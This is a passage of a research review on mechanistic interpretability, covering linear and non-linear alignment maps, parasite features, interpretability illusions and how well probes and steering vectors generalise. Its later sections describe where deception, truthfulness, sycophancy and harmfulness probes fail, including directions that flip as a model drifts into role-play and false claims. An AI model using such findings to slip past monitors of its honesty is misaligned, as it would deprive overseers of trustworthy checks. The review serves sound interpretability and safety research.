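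Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations between the days on the circle either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. The days also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that the preceding words cause for all seven days.

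These results weaken the argument from curved steering, at least for weekdays. If the points between Monday and Tuesday don't represent anything in the model, a curve through them is no more faithful than a straight line, even if it gives tidier outputs near the end of the network. Swapping one day for another is still a sensible intervention, and a linear map is enough for it. But days are discrete, so the result may not extend to ages or colours, as Gupta and colleagues accept. They are also unsure how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations that a model actually produces.

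A model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute. Feucht and colleagues (2026) conclude that Llama reasons about such concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. If so, the circle in that model might come more from the statistics that Karkada and colleagues describe than from any use of angles.

### Circles made of single directions

A different reply is that a circle may consist of ordinary linear features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Each word adds its own vector to the compressed state, so every feature has exactly one direction, yet the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle.

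Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between features in superposition can help when the features tend to occur together, whereas the usual account treats overlap as noise to keep small. If "December" is in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to be there too, so a network with limited room can use the vector for one to help reconstruct the other. The vectors for neighbouring months overlap for the same reason, which places the months in a ring. A linear decoder could still recover which months were present, with an R² of 0.98. When the network had more room, the months' vectors moved towards right angles and the ring disappeared.

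This result shows that a circle doesn't prove that a feature needs two dimensions. It can't show that language models build their circles this way, because the small network's design guaranteed that each word would have its own direction.

Prieto and colleagues also describe circles that correlation can't explain, because no two inputs in the tasks occur together more often than any others. They trained small networks to do modular addition, where numbers wrap around, or to say in which direction one American city lies from another. The networks learned the sine and cosine of an angle in the first task and map coordinates in the second. When the researchers kept only the activation directions for these quantities and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy stayed at 94% for addition and 93% for the cities. When they removed those directions instead, accuracy fell to 3% and 22%.

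Linear maps can read the features in both networks, but the features differ. In the word network, each month is a separate yes-or-no feature, and the points between months have no meaning. The variable in the addition network is an angle, so every point on the circle could mean something. Llama's separate weekday states look more like the months, but the claim that models add days by combining angles requires the variable to be an angle, as in the addition network. Neither a picture of a circle nor an interchange intervention that always swaps one whole day for another can show which kind of feature a model uses.

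### Linearity near a point

Part of the linear picture also holds within a small region. In the seven-day example, moving Monday from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) follows the direction of the circle at that point and ends only 0.5% further from the centre. A fixed vector therefore works for short steps, although Monday and Friday need different vectors.

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) use this to separate linear features from curved ones. The tangent space at a point contains the directions in which the activations can vary nearby. If a feature has a fixed direction and only its strength varies, its contribution to the activations lies in the tangent space. If it instead traces a circle centred on the origin, its contribution is at right angles to the circle's tangent. Projecting the activations onto the tangent space should therefore keep the linear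 features and remove the circular ones.

They tested this on a network with 16-dimensional activations, which they trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to copy a list of eight values. The addition used two circles. When they projected the activations onto the tangent space, the network still copied almost perfectly, but its addition was no better than chance. Keeping only the part perpendicular to the tangent space had the opposite effect. The method worked well when they calculated the tangent space from how changes to the input move the activations, and less well when they estimated it from neighbouring activations.

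Perfect circles are the easiest case, as Mackey and colleagues say, and other curves may leave a remainder in the tangent space. They also report that in pretrained language models, most of the content they could interpret was in the tangent part, except in some tasks with known curved geometry. But they interpreted it with a linear readout, which is likely to favour linear content. Local linearity also doesn't justify a single rotation for the whole layer, since every smooth curve is nearly straight at a small enough scale.

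### What the missing examples mean

Geiger, Harding and Icard write that there is no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The circles and spirals are not counterexamples, because each fits in a linear subspace. The layered memory would be a counterexample, but it comes from small networks trained only to repeat sequences. OthelloGPT's encoding of the board was first read as non-linear, but it is linear under new labels. In pretrained models, the closest to a counterexample are the rarely mentioned facts that Merullo and colleagues' linear approximation failed to capture, and nobody has shown how the models encode them.

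The lack of examples is less reassuring because researchers haven't looked for them with tools that could find them. In the 64-neuron networks, a linear search scored 0%, the same as it would for a variable that wasn't there. Csordás and colleagues kept looking because they knew the network had to store the symbols somewhere. Researchers rarely know which intermediate variables to expect in a language model, so they may take a failed search as evidence against the algorithm when the search failed only because the map was linear.

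Allowing any map would not help, since flexible maps find algorithms even in untrained networks. But a non-linear map doesn't have to be flexible. For 64 neurons, the layered intervention has 2,176 learned numbers, and a rotation has 2,016 degrees of freedom. This comparison slightly favors the layered intervention, because the researcher also has to supply the symbol to remove. The intervention succeeded with about as much freedom as a linear map because Csordás and colleagues worked out the form of the encoding from the network's gates.

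## The view that linearity is not enough, or not the right restriction

A linear map can also fail in the opposite way, by finding a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* describes how this happens. One direction in the activations separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it, and an unrelated direction controls the output. A linear map can combine the two, so that interchange interventions make the property seem to control the output even though it doesn't. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

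### How a map joins unrelated directions

In English, verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not in gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine a language model that follows this rule and add one neuron to it. The neuron's value is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before.

Let g be the new neuron's activation. Let n be the activation along a direction that controls the verb, which is plural when n is above 0, and suppose that n is −3 for singular subjects. A sentence about a man then gives (g, n) = (−1, −3), and one about a woman gives (1, −3). This linear map is invertible:

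(g, n) → (g, n − 2g)

The sentence about a man becomes (−1, −1). Copying the first coordinate from the sentence about a woman gives (1, −1), and converting back gives g = 1 and n = 1, so the verb is now plural. The researcher meant to change only gender, but raising g by 2 while keeping n − 2g fixed also raises n by 4.

For any invertible matrix, swapping the first coordinate produces

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

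where r is the first row of the matrix and w is the first column of its inverse. The only constraint on the pair is that r · w = 1, so a linear map can read a feature along one direction and write the change along another. This freedom is what allowed a linear map to separate the variables in the earlier encoding h = (b₁ + b₂, b₂), where no rotation could. It also makes parasite features possible.

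The theorem in *Parasite Features* requires a separating direction and a steering direction that are not parallel. Inputs with the same value of the property must also lie close together along the separating direction, relative to their distance from the point where steering changes the output. When base and source differ in the property, the map can multiply the difference between their readings until it pushes the activations past that point. The map also multiplies the small difference between inputs with the same value, which is why they have to be close. The two directions need not be connected in the network. The proof does assume that the network already gives the algorithm's answer without intervention, which is true of addition but not of a rule that gives women plural verbs.

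Rotations have less freedom, because r and w must be the same vector. In the example, a rotation that mixes g and n equally would raise n only from −3 to −2, and the verb would stay singular. But if n had been −0.5, the same rotation would have made the verb plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, in which the two groups of inputs must be much further apart.

The weak point in the definition is the word "unrelated". The researchers admit that it is hard to say when two directions in a network operate independently. They suggest it should usually be enough that the directions concern things unconnected in the training data, or that moving along one doesn't affect where the other changes the output.

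### Gender and verbs, carrying and adding

Their experiments used a class of maps only slightly larger than the rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The version they trained stretches or shrinks those two coordinates along two perpendicular axes, which adds just three degrees of freedom. They then swapped one of the two coordinates.

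They first tried to make the verb form depend on the subject's gender in Pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters. After "The man next to the counter", the target was *is*, and after "The woman next to the counter", it was *are*. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. The maps had a strong effect in many layers, while plain rotations had a less consistent effect.

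Results from two other models suggest that rotations aren't always safer. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, the larger class of maps made the target verb about 17 times more likely relative to the alternative, compared with about 8 times for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did at least as well, making it about 13 times more likely, compared with about 12 times for the larger class. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open whether those rotations had found parasite features.

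The carry digit is a more worrying case than gender agreement. Nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender, but a benchmark for interpretability methods had included the carry digit as a plausible variable. The hypothesised algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and adds the tens digits. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, then copying the carry variable from source to base should make the model answer 81.

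Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but plain rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it. The larger class of maps found it in several layers, most clearly in layer 20. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model had contained the variable from the start and that rotations were too restrictive to find it.

Further results count against that conclusion. When the researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional space they had found with the map, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the model's answer changed along the other. In a comparison case where subject number does control the verb, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produces its output.

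They also removed the two dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If the model got its carry from this subspace, one would expect far more wrong answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The third result is the most convincing. The researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry digit change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible algorithm for addition uses a carry to add 7, so the success with 10 is weak evidence of how the model adds. The model could still have a carry variable somewhere else or in a non-linear encoding.

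New test examples alone didn't expose these features. In another experiment, a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, appeared to control the model's judgement of its sentiment. On sentences made from words absent from training, the swap made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

One could allow only rotations, but these miss real variables whose directions are not at right angles to each other. Even among linear maps, allowing a wider range makes it possible to find more real variables but also more false ones.

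### An earlier dispute about misleading subspaces

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already warned that DAS could create a variable instead of finding one. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x through three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third neuron carries the signal. The first doesn't affect the output, and the second would but is always 0. Suppose the base has x = 1, the source has x = 5, and a researcher swaps the activations along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The base changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped the third neuron's activation. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

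They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the kind of task that Sutter and colleagues later gave to Pythia, in which the model must name the person who receives something. They used DAS to look for one direction representing whether the giver was named first or second. They ran it on an MLP layer, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to this task, and on the residual stream, the running total to which each block of the model adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

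| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, the disconnected part is whatever the outgoing weights multiply to zero, which is true of at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions. If the direction carries the signal, removing that part should make no difference, yet most of the effect disappeared. Every direction in the residual stream can affect something later, so there the researchers removed the part that three important attention heads cannot read. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

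Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these are illusions. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, which can include directions that later weights cancel, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, removing that part from the third neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation a swap along this remainder keeps only 20% of the effect. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

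That calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, as swapping along a direction normally requires. Rescaling removes the loss here, since the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the loss even larger. The misleading direction also passes the test, because its remainder points the same way. The three-neuron network therefore can't show whether the test works. The results from GPT-2 are better evidence that the test can distinguish between directions, because its outcomes differed so much between the two places.

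Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction matters much. Swapping it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of the model contribute to this signal, so one that shifts the log-odds by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Their experiment on recalling facts is easier to fault. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so success shows little more than that some direction can produce the source's answer.

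The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a real part of a network. Rotating the coordinates of the three-neuron network can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal and turn the "correct" one into a mixture. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but answer that a similar rotation in a language model would have to mix attention heads with MLP layers, which seem to do different jobs. They also expect to find a misleading direction in every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model, and they think it unlikely that all those layers take part in the task. The two sides have since come closer, and Geiger, an author of the reply, is also an author of the version of the original paper published in 2024.

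Wu and colleagues' defense of the MLP direction is harder to apply to parasite features. A parasite feature's separating direction need not be disconnected, since the network may use it for something else, and ordinary inputs can activate its steering direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where a direction is less likely to be misleading, and checking the results with other tests. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues found their parasite features in the residual stream, so running DAS there isn't enough by itself.

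### Activations that the network never produces

An interchange intervention takes each part of the altered activations from a real input, but the combination may be one that no real input produces. Suppose the activations for a class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that some swap of this kind will leave the range of natural activations unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including a version of DAS.

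Some of these changes are harmless. The activations may have moved in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, or a later layer may respond only to whether a number is positive or negative. Some divergence is also hard to avoid, because to separate two variables that always occur together, a researcher has to create a state in which only one has changed.

Other changes activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which natural inputs don't use. They built a small network in which a positive score means class A, and class A inputs get a positive score through one of two neurons. A third neuron is inactive for every natural input. When the researchers took an input from class B and added the average difference between the classes, the score became positive, as intended, but in one of the two cases all of it came from the third neuron.

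A hidden pathway can also have effects that the original test misses. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activations produce class A in most contexts, but a context signal between 0.75 and 1 switches the answer to a third class. Normally the signal must exceed 1 to do this. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range.

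They also suggest training maps to keep that distance small. Their method finds natural inputs that have the intended values of the variables, averages their activations, and penalises the map when the altered activations are far from that average. With a small penalty, a map for a seven-billion-parameter language model produced more natural activations without reducing IIA. In an artificial task, a related penalty reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with and without it. Maps trained this way also worked better on classes of input absent from their training.

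This penalty supplements a linear map. Grant and colleagues say that it reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. The penalty may also miss parasite features, because the altered activations may be ones that the network often produces on other inputs.

### Other ways to choose a map

In the debate among neuroscientists about linear maps, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond linear regression* that the choice of map should depend on the aim of the study. Any map that predicts new data well will do for a researcher who only wants to know whether a brain area contains some information, or for one who wants to simulate the brain accurately enough to run experiments on a computer.

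Comparing two sets of features requires a more restricted map. Suppose researchers want to know whether an early or a late layer of an image classifier better matches part of the visual system. A flexible map could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's, which would hide the difference between them. A linear map can do little computation of its own, so it helps preserve that difference. It also helps when researchers want to interpret the weight of each feature. The features must have a clear meaning, though, and correlations between them can make the weights misleading.

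Ivanova and colleagues therefore propose estimating how complex each map is instead of classifying it as linear or non-linear. They drop linearity as a general requirement but keep it for some purposes. Searching a network for an algorithm is most like comparing sets of features, because in both cases the map must not perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. A limit on complexity would suit that aim, and it could allow simple non-linear maps like the one for the recurrent networks' layered memory. But it would do little to exclude parasite features, because the maps that revealed the carry digit were barely more complex than rotations, which had failed to reveal it.

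Thobani and colleagues (2025) have the opposite concern about brain research, that arbitrary linear maps are too permissive. Such a map can combine any units with any weights, so it can hide differences in how two systems are organised. This is a reason to exclude some linear maps, but not by itself a reason to exclude every non-linear one.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, argues that researchers currently choose alignment maps from an essentially unconstrained set, which makes their results hard to reproduce and generalise. As a different kind of limit, it proposes using linguistic theory to state in advance which maps are acceptable, in a form that evidence could refute. Its case studies come from phonology (the sound systems of languages) and morphology (the structure of words), and cover models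 trained on phonemes, on text, and on speech and text together.

Constraints like these would add to a restriction on the map's form, since they concern what the variables mean and how they relate. For example, a researcher could use English grammar to reject a map in which the subject's gender controls the verb's number, however well the map performs. But a network may have learned to handle language in a way that linguists haven't described, and a strict theory would then exclude the correct map.

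Theory would also have been no help with the carry digit, because carrying a one is exactly how people learn to add.

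## Whether variables found with linear maps predict behaviour on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard's main evidence for their argument is a study that Icard also worked on. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used DAS to find causal variables in a language model on ordinary inputs, then tested whether those variables could be used to detect the model's mistakes on unusual ones.

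Huang and colleagues wanted to judge, without an answer key, whether a model's answer is correct. People usually rely on the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer, or on a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Both can stop working when the inputs change. Huang and colleagues reasoned that when a model gets familiar inputs right by running a known algorithm, it will probably get a new input right if it runs the same algorithm and wrong if it doesn't.

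### Five tasks and ten changes

They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on five tasks and changed the inputs for each task in two ways.

| Task | Causal variables | Changes to the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prices: say whether an item's price lies between two others | Whether it is above the lower price; whether it is below the upper price | Lira signs instead of dollar signs; typos |
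| Names: say who receives an object | Whether the giver was named first or second | Chinese names; a rephrased question |
| Cities: name a city's country | The country | A prompt in Japanese; two example cities from a single country |
| Exams: answer multiple-choice questions | The position of the chosen option | Options labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo"; an extra option stating that the answer is A |
| Harry Potter: hide all knowledge of the books, as instructed | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a rephrased question |

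None of the changes affects how the model should solve the task, since whether 7 lies between 5 and 9 doesn't depend on the currency. But each change made the model less accurate, by 1 to 27 percentage points. The algorithm is well understood for the price and name tasks but only partly for the others. For example, the exam questions cover 57 subjects, but the variable reflects only their multiple-choice format.

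Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Counterfactual simulation

The more successful of their two methods, counterfactual simulation, uses the interchange interventions described earlier. The new input is the source, and the bases are k familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. For each base, the researcher swaps in the variable from the new input, along the directions that DAS found, and compares the model's output with the algorithm's prediction for that swap:

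score = (number of swaps in which the two agree) / k

Averaging over many bases estimates how reliably the variable determines the output, regardless of the background. A second version of the method uses the probabilities of the first few words of the predicted output, so the researcher doesn't need a rule for extracting an answer from the text.

In a made-up example from the price task, the model has to determine whether an item at 7.25 lira costs between 5 and 9.50 lira. P is true if the price is above the lower bound, and Q is true if it is below the upper bound. Both are true here, so the right answer is "yes", but the model outputs "no".

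To check P, the researcher uses a base where only P is false, such as an item at $6.50 with bounds of $8 and $12. The model correctly says "no". If the model computed P as true for the lira question, copying that value into the base should change the answer to "yes". To check Q, the researcher does the same with an item at $7.75 and bounds of $2 and $6, where only Q is false. P has to be true in this base because the model may skip the second comparison when the first one fails. If both swaps produce "yes", the model made both comparisons correctly for the lira question, and its "no" doesn't follow from them, so the answer gets a low score.

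The method can miss a different kind of mistake. If the model had misread the lira prices and stored P as false, the first swap would leave the answer at "no". That matches the model's answer to the lira question, so a researcher would have no reason to doubt that answer. For some tasks, Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to be taken from the input itself, which would expose this mistake. But a researcher who can work out the variable's correct value from the input can often work out the answer too.

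### Value probing

The second method, value probing, avoids running the model again for every base. The researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar inputs to predict the variable's value from the activations. If it gives the possible values probabilities τ₁, …, τₘ, then

score = the largest of τ₁, …, τₘ

In the price task, the score is 0.97 if the classifier assigns a 97% probability to P being true, and 0.55 if it assigns 55%. The idea is that an unusual input may put the activations between the values the model normally uses, which would lower the score. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, the classifier needs no examples of wrong answers. But a linear classifier generally gives more extreme probabilities as the activations move away from its boundary, so activations far from anything familiar could also get a high score.

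### Results

The table gives the AUC-ROC for all five tasks on familiar inputs and for seven of the ten changes. The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each row.

| Inputs | Model's confidence | Linear probe, end of prompt | Linear probe, where the variable is | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
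| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Cities, familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| Exams, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Harry Potter, familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Prices in lira | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities, in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
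| Cities, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exams, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation clearly outperformed the other methods only on the names task, and ordinary linear probes did better on three of the tasks. When the inputs changed, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten cases, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

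Huang and colleagues varied the country of the example cities in the city task. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC-ROC for confidence fell to 0.739 at best, but it stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

The method did worse when the researchers knew less about the algorithm or the output. It did slightly worse than the model's confidence on familiar exam questions, and much worse on longer Harry Potter passages. The lira result also depended on extracting "yes" or "no" from the model's text. Without that step, the score fell from 0.856 to 0.624, no better than confidence. Value probing was only occasionally the best method, and for cities it was not far above guessing even on familiar inputs.

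### What the comparison isolates

Counterfactual simulation used more resources than the probes, including a known algorithm, many extra runs of the model, and usually a rule for reading the output. Its lead over them therefore can't be due only to having the right variable.

The two columns for linear probes give a cleaner comparison, because they differ only in where the probe is applied in the model. For exams and Harry Potter, the variable was at the end of the prompt, and the two probes had almost identical scores. For the other three tasks, the probe at the variable's location averaged 0.81 over the six changes, compared with 0.70 for the probe at the end of the prompt. Probes therefore predicted behaviour on new inputs better when they used activations that help cause the answer than when they used activations chosen by habit.

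But every map in this comparison was linear. DAS learned a rotation and the probes were linear classifiers, so the study isolates the effect of the variable's causal role, not the effect of linearity. It supports the claim that variables found with linear maps can help predict a model's behaviour, but gives no evidence that linear maps do this better than non-linear ones. Huang and colleagues point out that counterfactual simulation would also work with a non-linear map, and that how well linear maps generalise is an empirical question.

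In other respects this is a strong test of a linear map. The researchers fitted the map to familiar inputs, then tested it unchanged through interventions on new inputs, including many that the model got wrong. The prediction is more limited than in the example of the child and the arrows, though, because the model has already processed the new input and the method only classifies the model's answer as right or wrong.

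Variables with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but some variables in early layers had high IIA and still predicted mistakes on new inputs poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

### Why a probe can work on one dataset and fail on another

Huang and colleagues' probes at the end of the prompt are an example of a common problem. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses it in a simple case, where a network sees squares and circles that are either red or blue. Let u_red be the difference between the average activations for red squares and red circles, and u_blue the same for the blue shapes. A probe trained on the red shapes points along u_red, and along that direction the average blue square and the average blue circle are

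‖u_blue‖ cos θ

apart, where θ is the angle between the two differences. If θ is zero, the probe works as well as it could on blue shapes. At 90 degrees it can't tell them apart, and beyond 90 degrees it mistakes squares for circles.

Probes for truth provide examples close to all three cases. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statements also worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies did not work on those five kinds, and a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUC-ROC of about 0.28, so it usually ranked true and false in the wrong order. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for whether a model's own answer is correct often failed when moved between general knowledge, reading comprehension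 and arithmetic, and that their directions were nearly at right angles to each other.

Activations can still contain the information when a probe fails to transfer. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that linear probes for correctness did badly when trained on other datasets, but could do well on each dataset when trained on it. *Truthfulness Spectrum* found that a probe trained on all the kinds of truth in the study did well on all of them, and interprets this as evidence of a truth direction shared by every domain.

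A single probe that works in every domain does not show that the model has one variable for truth, because the probe could also work if the model had a separate variable for each domain. Suppose two domains represent truth along perpendicular directions of equal length. The direction halfway between them has 71% of the separation between true and false statements in each domain, which may be enough for one probe to classify both.

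Results also differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes to detect sycophancy about facts and about opinions, with an AUC-ROC above 0.90 for each. Using a probe on the other kind of sycophancy lowered the AUC-ROC by only 0.06 or 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether 46 vision models share directions across kinds of image that have little in common, such as written digits and hands. Almost all the models had clear directions for a concept within one kind of image, but the directions often differed between kinds. Models with stronger linear structure within each kind also tended to share more of it between kinds. This correlation fits the idea that linear encoding and generalisation go together, though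 it concerns whether directions carry over, not whether the models perform better.

Sometimes a probe fails on new inputs because it learned a property that only correlated with the intended one in its training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to judge how well language learners write. Their average agreement with human ratings fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on new collections of texts, where they were barely better than a simple baseline. The probes had apparently relied on the language and topic of each text.

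### Probes that carry over

Other probes still work well on new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe once to detect when a model mixes up which details in a prompt belong together, then tested it with new vocabulary, new surrounding text and more interference. The probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models under each change alone, and in five of the six under two changes at once.

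Whether a probe works on new inputs can depend on the layer it reads, and a layer that works well for one feature may work poorly for another. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained probes to read the direction of cause and effect from questions about real things, then tested them on questions about made-up ones. The probes scored near chance in every layer up to the 16th, but reached 0.844 and 0.913 in the 24th. By contrast, *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) found that probing and steering for truthfulness, refusal and similar features worked best near the middle of the network.

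A probe that ranks new inputs correctly may still misclassify them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four model families, then applied them to later versions of the same models. The harmfulness direction had turned by up to 35 degrees, but AUC-ROC hardly changed. By the formula above, a 35-degree turn would leave 82% of the separation. However, a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. AUC-ROC depends only on the ranking, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it. The same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' scores.

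A linear map may still be too flexible to predict new cases well, and researchers have had some success by restricting linear probes further. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* limited probes for deception in Llama-3.1-8B to a few of the main directions in which the training activations vary. On three new datasets, these probes did almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* instead splits a concept's direction into a part shared by several contexts and parts specific to each.

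### Directions that flip during a conversation

The inputs don't have to come from a new dataset for a direction to stop working. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They then placed the questions at different points in a conversation and measured

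margin = sum over questions of [score(right answer) − score(wrong answer)]

A positive margin means that the probe still favours the right answers, and a negative one means that it favours the wrong ones.

In the first test, a user said it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers. The margin turned negative within a few exchanges. The model's accuracy on general questions also fell from 99% to 12%, so the probe might have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day instructions, so that it had to favour true answers in both cases.

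The new probe flipped as well. In one conversation, the model's lines include claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describe the model as a god. By the end, the margin was still positive for general science questions but negative for questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, while on general questions it was still 95%. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. A science fiction story on a similar theme had much less effect.

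These results count against using such a probe as a lie detector. They count less clearly against using it to predict behaviour, because the direction flipped on the same questions that the model began to get wrong. The direction may encode something like "the right answer for the role I am playing", which Lampinen and colleagues consider plausible. If so, the linear map tracked the same variable throughout, and only the researchers' label for it was wrong. But Lampinen and colleagues didn't test whether the direction causes the answers, and they used only a small number of conversations. The direction also changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version of the model and more in the larger ones, so a probe that is stable in a small model may not be stable in a large one.

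### When steering vectors fail

Steering is a harder test than probing, because the direction has to change the model's behaviour. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reported that the effect of a steering vector varies greatly between inputs, even among inputs like those used to make it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the vectors. Vectors from all seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

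Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason in 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, with activations h⁺ and h⁻. The steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/n) × the sum of (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) over all n questions

Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as v, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along v. Researchers can measure both before steering the model, so they could use these measurements to predict that a vector will be unreliable. Braun concludes that steering fails when a direction poorly approximates how the model encodes the behaviour. Another possible explanation is that a set of questions mixes several behaviours, each with its own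 direction, which would also make the differences disagree.

A feature can also be present in a layer without researchers being able to use it to control the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how strongly a concept in a middle layer lines up with the step that turns the last layer into words. For 24 groups of concepts, this measure was a good predictor of the largest effect of steering, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Steering had no effect when a concept was present but not lined up with the output. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same steering can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

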